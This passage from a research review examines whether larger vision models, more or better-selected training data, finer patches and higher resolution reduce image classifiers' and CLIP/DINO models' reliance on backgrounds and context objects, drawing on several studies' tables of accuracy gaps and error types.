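Dreyer and colleagues found the misleading photos by analysing ViT-B/16, which puts that model at a disadvantage against models not used in the selection. The largest model, ViT-H/14, was trained on a different dataset, so differences in its results may not be due to size alone. The fairest evidence on the effect of size is the comparison between ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, which were trained on the same version of DataComp but also differ in patch size.

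On pasted objects, Bersch and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit of size stops earlier. For several Vision Transformers, they repeated their main test with distances taken from other classifiers' weights. These are the average declines in accuracy from the nearest backgrounds to the farthest:

| Network | Image width | Patches | Decline in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 224 | 196 | 14.2 |
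| ViT-B/32 | 224 | 49 | 14.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 224 | 196 | 8.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 384 | 576 | 8.7 |
| ViT-L/16 | 224 | 196 | 9.4 |

Going from the small to the base size reduced the decline by 5.4 points, but going from base to large did not reduce it further. Larger convolutional networks did not improve either, with declines of 10.5 points for ResNet-50 and 10.9 for the deeper ResNet-101. Finer patches reduced the decline as much as going from small to base. Higher resolution made almost no difference on this measure, but it reduced the decline from 9.8 to 7.9 points when each network's own weights defined the distance.

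The decline appeared in all 35 models, from ResNet-34 to large versions of BEiT and ConvNeXt. Bersch and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression for each model to estimate how the odds of a correct answer change with distance. From the nearest backgrounds to the farthest, the fitted odds fell by about 24% for the least affected model and 37% for the most affected.

### More training data, and different data

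A natural expectation is that a model trained on billions of pictures has met more unusual combinations and will cope with them better. Gairola and colleagues found the opposite pattern. At the base size, the average gap on their generated scenes was larger for models with more training data:

| Model | Training data | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million captioned pictures | 10.8 |
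| OpenCLIP | 2 billion captioned pictures | 14.7 |
| DINOv1 | ImageNet, without labels | 19.3 |
| DINOv2 | 142 million unlabelled images | 21.5 |
| DINOv3 | 1.7 billion unlabelled images | 23.9 |

They conclude that more pretraining data does not narrow the gap. On natural COCO photos, the gap was also slightly larger for OpenCLIP than for CLIP, but the difference could easily be noise.

The results show that more training pictures don't always reduce sensitivity, but they don't establish that more data causes higher sensitivity, because other things changed along with the amount of data. OpenAI and LAION collected different pictures. The three DINO versions differ in training method as well as in data, and DINOv2 usually has slightly smaller patches than the other two.

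Low scores could also make the older DINO models look less sensitive than they are. The DINOv3 probe averaged 63.5% on typical scenes and 39.6% on atypical ones. If a DINOv1 probe scored much lower on typical scenes, its score had less room to fall, like that of the weak model in the invented example. Comparing the models' scores on typical scenes would show whether this explains the trend.

Whatever the cause, the difference between the two CLIP models is large compared with the effect of size. OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14 had a gap of 11.0 points, about the same as the much smaller CLIP model trained on OpenAI's images, so the change of training data roughly cancelled the benefit of the larger size.

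A cleaner test would be to train the same network on random samples of different sizes from one collection. Xiao and colleagues did this on a small scale with a version of their nine-class dataset, where the largest training set had 16 times as many images as the smallest. More data raised accuracy on every kind of test image, but the gap between matching and random backgrounds stayed almost the same, so the error ratio must have gone up. A sixteenfold increase within ImageNet may not be a good guide to collections a thousand times larger, but the rise in the error ratio is consistent with the newer results.

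This outcome makes sense if the additional pictures contain the same regularities. Suppose 90% of the malamutes in a collection appear on snow. Doubling the collection at random doubles the number of malamutes on both grass and snow, so snow remains just as good a clue. Adding pictures chosen to break the pattern would weaken the clue. This fits Gairola and colleagues' finding that pasting varied companion objects into COCO's training photos nearly removed the gap on generated scenes, without the billions of extra images.

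### CounterAnimals across sizes and collections

The natural photos in CounterAnimals also suggest that the choice of test data matters. Among the CLIP models trained on the same LAION collection, ViT-B/32 lost far more accuracy on the counter group than ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 did. Wang and colleagues used that ViT-B/32 to choose the two groups, so this difference exaggerates the benefit of finer patches and greater size.

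Models of the same size also differ. Among the ViT-L/14 models, the one trained on the LAION collection lost the most, OpenAI's lost less, and the one trained on DataComp lost the least. A ViT-H/14 trained on DFN, another filtered collection, lost even less, but it differs in both network size and training data, so its smaller loss can't be attributed entirely to either.

When Rubinstein and colleagues tested models on images without backgrounds, the gap narrowed for OpenAI's model but not for the DataComp and DFN models. This may mean that those two relied less on backgrounds. However, the test also enlarged the animals, so it is only suggestive evidence that better-selected data reduces this reliance.

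### Errors in the largest CLIP models

Accuracy gaps don't measure whether strong models make the same kinds of error as weak ones. Agarwal and colleagues classified the errors of 18 CLIP-style models on COVAR, whose edited images show the same objects on many backgrounds. They report that the largest models still make many errors caused by the background, especially when the object is small, and conclude that scaling alone can't solve the problem.

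Their figures are shares of each model's errors, so the next table converts them into errors per 100 images. The first four columns of numbers are for images with a new background, and the last is for images that also have a smaller object.

| Model | All errors | Background-driven | Fine-grained | Other | Background-driven, smaller object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 52.1 | 7.3 | 19.4 | 25.4 | 29.8 |
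| OpenAI ViT-B/16 | 47.8 | 7.5 | 20.9 | 19.5 | 25.4 |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 43.5 | 7.4 | 19.3 | 16.8 | 21.6 |
| LAION ViT-L/14 | 40.3 | 6.8 | 20.1 | 13.4 | 24.8 |
| LAION ViT-H/14 | 39.8 | 6.5 | 21.8 | 11.5 | 23.3 |
| LAION ViT-bigG/14 | 38.4 | 6.8 | 19.7 | 11.9 | 21.7 |
| DFN ViT-H/14, 378 pixels | 34.8 | 5.5 | 18.9 | 10.3 | 18.5 |

When objects were their normal size, background-driven errors hardly changed as the OpenAI and LAION models grew. When objects were smaller, and so gave less information, these errors fell steadily as the models grew, from 29.8 to 21.6 per 100 images for OpenAI and from 24.8 to 21.7 for LAION. Agarwal and colleagues are right that the problem remains, since the largest LAION model still made a background-driven error on about one in five images with a small object.

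Errors between similar classes improved even less. The models' total error rates ranged from 52.1% to 34.8%, but all seven made 19 to 22 fine-grained errors per 100 images. Nearly all the improvement came from the remaining category of errors, which fell from 25.4 to 10.3 per 100 images. Agarwal and colleagues count context objects as part of the foreground, so this category may include some answers naming a distracting object, along with other gross mistakes.

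If the fine-grained percentages are shares of foreground-driven errors only, as the workshop version of the study defines them, the fine-grained counts would all be about 14–18% lower but still nearly the same for weak and strong models. The result also resembles Rayeed and colleagues' finding that increasing the size of multimodal models improved their naming of broad biological groups much more than their naming of species. As models get stronger, they may stop mistaking an object for something unrelated, such as a siamang for a bucket, before they stop mistaking it for something similar, such as a siamang for a chimpanzee.

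The fine-grained figures could also stay stable even if context decides between look-alikes more or less often in stronger models, because errors like the one in the snow and malamute example usually count as fine-grained.

### Data quality and input detail on COVAR

Four of the 18 models have the same size, patch width and resolution (ViT-L/14, with images 224 pixels wide) but different training data, so they are useful for comparing datasets. The figures are again background-driven errors per 100 images.

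| Training data | Normal object | Smaller object |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7.4 | 21.6 |
| LAION-2B | 6.8 | 24.8 |
| DFN-2B | 6.4 | 20.4 |
| DataComp-1B | 5.9 | 20.4 |

The DataComp model made fewer background-driven errors than the LAION model, although it was trained on a smaller collection. Agarwal and colleagues see this as evidence that the quality of data matters as much as the size of the model. The comparison suggests that data selection matters, but it doesn't show which property of DataComp helped. DataComp's builders didn't select pictures to separate objects from their usual surroundings, so another property, such as closer agreement between pictures and captions, may explain the difference.

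The comparison between CLIP, trained on OpenAI's pictures, and OpenCLIP, trained on LAION, also depends on the test. OpenCLIP was more sensitive than CLIP on Gairola and colleagues' scenes. On COVAR, it made slightly fewer background-driven errors than CLIP with normal-sized objects but more with small ones.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend smaller patches because they consistently reduce reliance on backgrounds. Results from two DataComp models strongly support this. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 were almost equally accurate on new backgrounds, at 55.8% and 55.7%, but ViT-B/32, which has larger patches, made 10.4 background-driven errors per 100 images, while ViT-B/16 made 6.3. For small objects, the rates were 38.4 and 22.2.

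The two OpenAI models in the earlier table don't show this pattern for normal objects. The one with coarser patches made 7.3 background-driven errors and the one with finer patches made 7.5. Finer patches did help with small objects. One reason may be that an object 28 pixels wide fits within a single 32-pixel patch, so the network mixes its colours and edges with the background's from the first step.

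Higher resolution did not consistently reduce errors. Increasing the image width from 224 to 336 pixels reduced background-driven errors on small objects from 21.6 to 19.4 per 100 for OpenAI's ViT-L/14. For a SigLIP2 model, increasing it from 384 to 512 pixels raised them from 22.9 to 25.0. If the original image is small or blurred, enlarging it gives the model more patches but no new information about the object.

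### Higher accuracy without a larger model

Training methods can raise accuracy without changing the network or its training photos. Gairola and colleagues trained the detector Co-DINO and fine-tuned DINOv3 on COCO, each with and without the usual random flips, crops and resizing. The table's overall score is average precision for Co-DINO and F1 for DINOv3.

| Model | Random changes in training | Overall score | Gap, COCO photos | Gap, generated scenes |
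|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-DINO, ResNet-50 | None | 43.5 | 8.7 | 7.0 |
| Co-DINO, ResNet-50 | Standard | 51.8 | 9.2 | 6.3 |
| DINOv3, ViT-B | None | 78.9 | 7.7 | 19.2 |
| DINOv3, ViT-B | Standard | 81.9 | 5.5 | 22.2 |

Standard training made both models more accurate. It widened the gap on photos and narrowed it on generated scenes for Co-DINO, and did the reverse for DINOv3. The differences on photos are small enough to be noise, but the differences on generated scenes still give no consistent evidence that a more accurate model is less sensitive.

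Another version of DINOv3, trained with XPaste, scored 82.1% overall, almost the same as the version with standard training, but had practically no gap on generated scenes. Two models of equal size and nearly equal accuracy on COCO can therefore differ greatly in their sensitivity to unusual context objects, and an ordinary test set won't show which is more sensitive.

The choice of measure matters here too. Compared with a linear probe on the frozen encoder, standard fine-tuning raised DINOv3's average F1 on generated scenes from 63.5% to 89.7% for typical scenes and from 39.6% to 67.5% for atypical ones. The gap between typical and atypical scenes fell slightly, from 23.9 to 22.2 points. But the distance from a perfect score was 1.7 times as large for atypical scenes as for typical ones with the probe, and 3.2 times as large after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning removed a much larger share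 of that distance for typical scenes.

On natural photos, the Co-DINO detector's gap was about 4 points smaller with Swin-L, a large Transformer, than with the smaller ResNet-50. The two networks also differ in architecture and pretraining, so this is weaker evidence about size than the comparison within OpenCLIP. Training the Swin-L detector three times as long hardly changed its gap.

### Multimodal language models

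Multimodal language models are often much larger than the encoders discussed so far, and they can follow an instruction to attend to one object. Gairola and colleagues tested only one, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which has about seven billion weights. It had smaller gaps on generated scenes than CLIP and the DINOv3 probe.

Size is only one possible reason, because the researchers scored the models differently. For example, LLaVA-OneVision's F1 score gave every class equal weight, whereas DINOv3's counted all labels together. A researcher could test whether the language model made the difference by attaching a linear probe to LLaVA-OneVision's own image encoder and scoring both sets of answers the same way.

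Gairola and colleagues, Bersch and colleagues, and Agarwal and colleagues did not test any GPT, Claude or Gemini model, so their results can't show how easily unusual surroundings mislead the strongest models of late 2026. The XPaste comparison shows that high accuracy on ordinary photos doesn't settle the question either. Volkov and colleagues report an encouraging result: Gemma 4 beat the usually more accurate EVA-02 at naming the most noticeable object in cluttered photos. However, their test measured how models choose between objects that are all present, and did not vary which objects appeared together.

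A test of these models should also check whether they report things that aren't there. A model could learn from text as well as pictures that forks accompany knives, so it might mention a missing fork when shown a dinner table. Suppose that when a fork is present, a model finds it in 98% of usual scenes and 96% of unusual ones, but when there is no fork, it still reports one in 15% of table scenes and 1% of street scenes. The typicality gap is only 2 points, but the 14-point gap in false reports shows a much stronger influence of context, which a test that includes only scenes with forks would miss.
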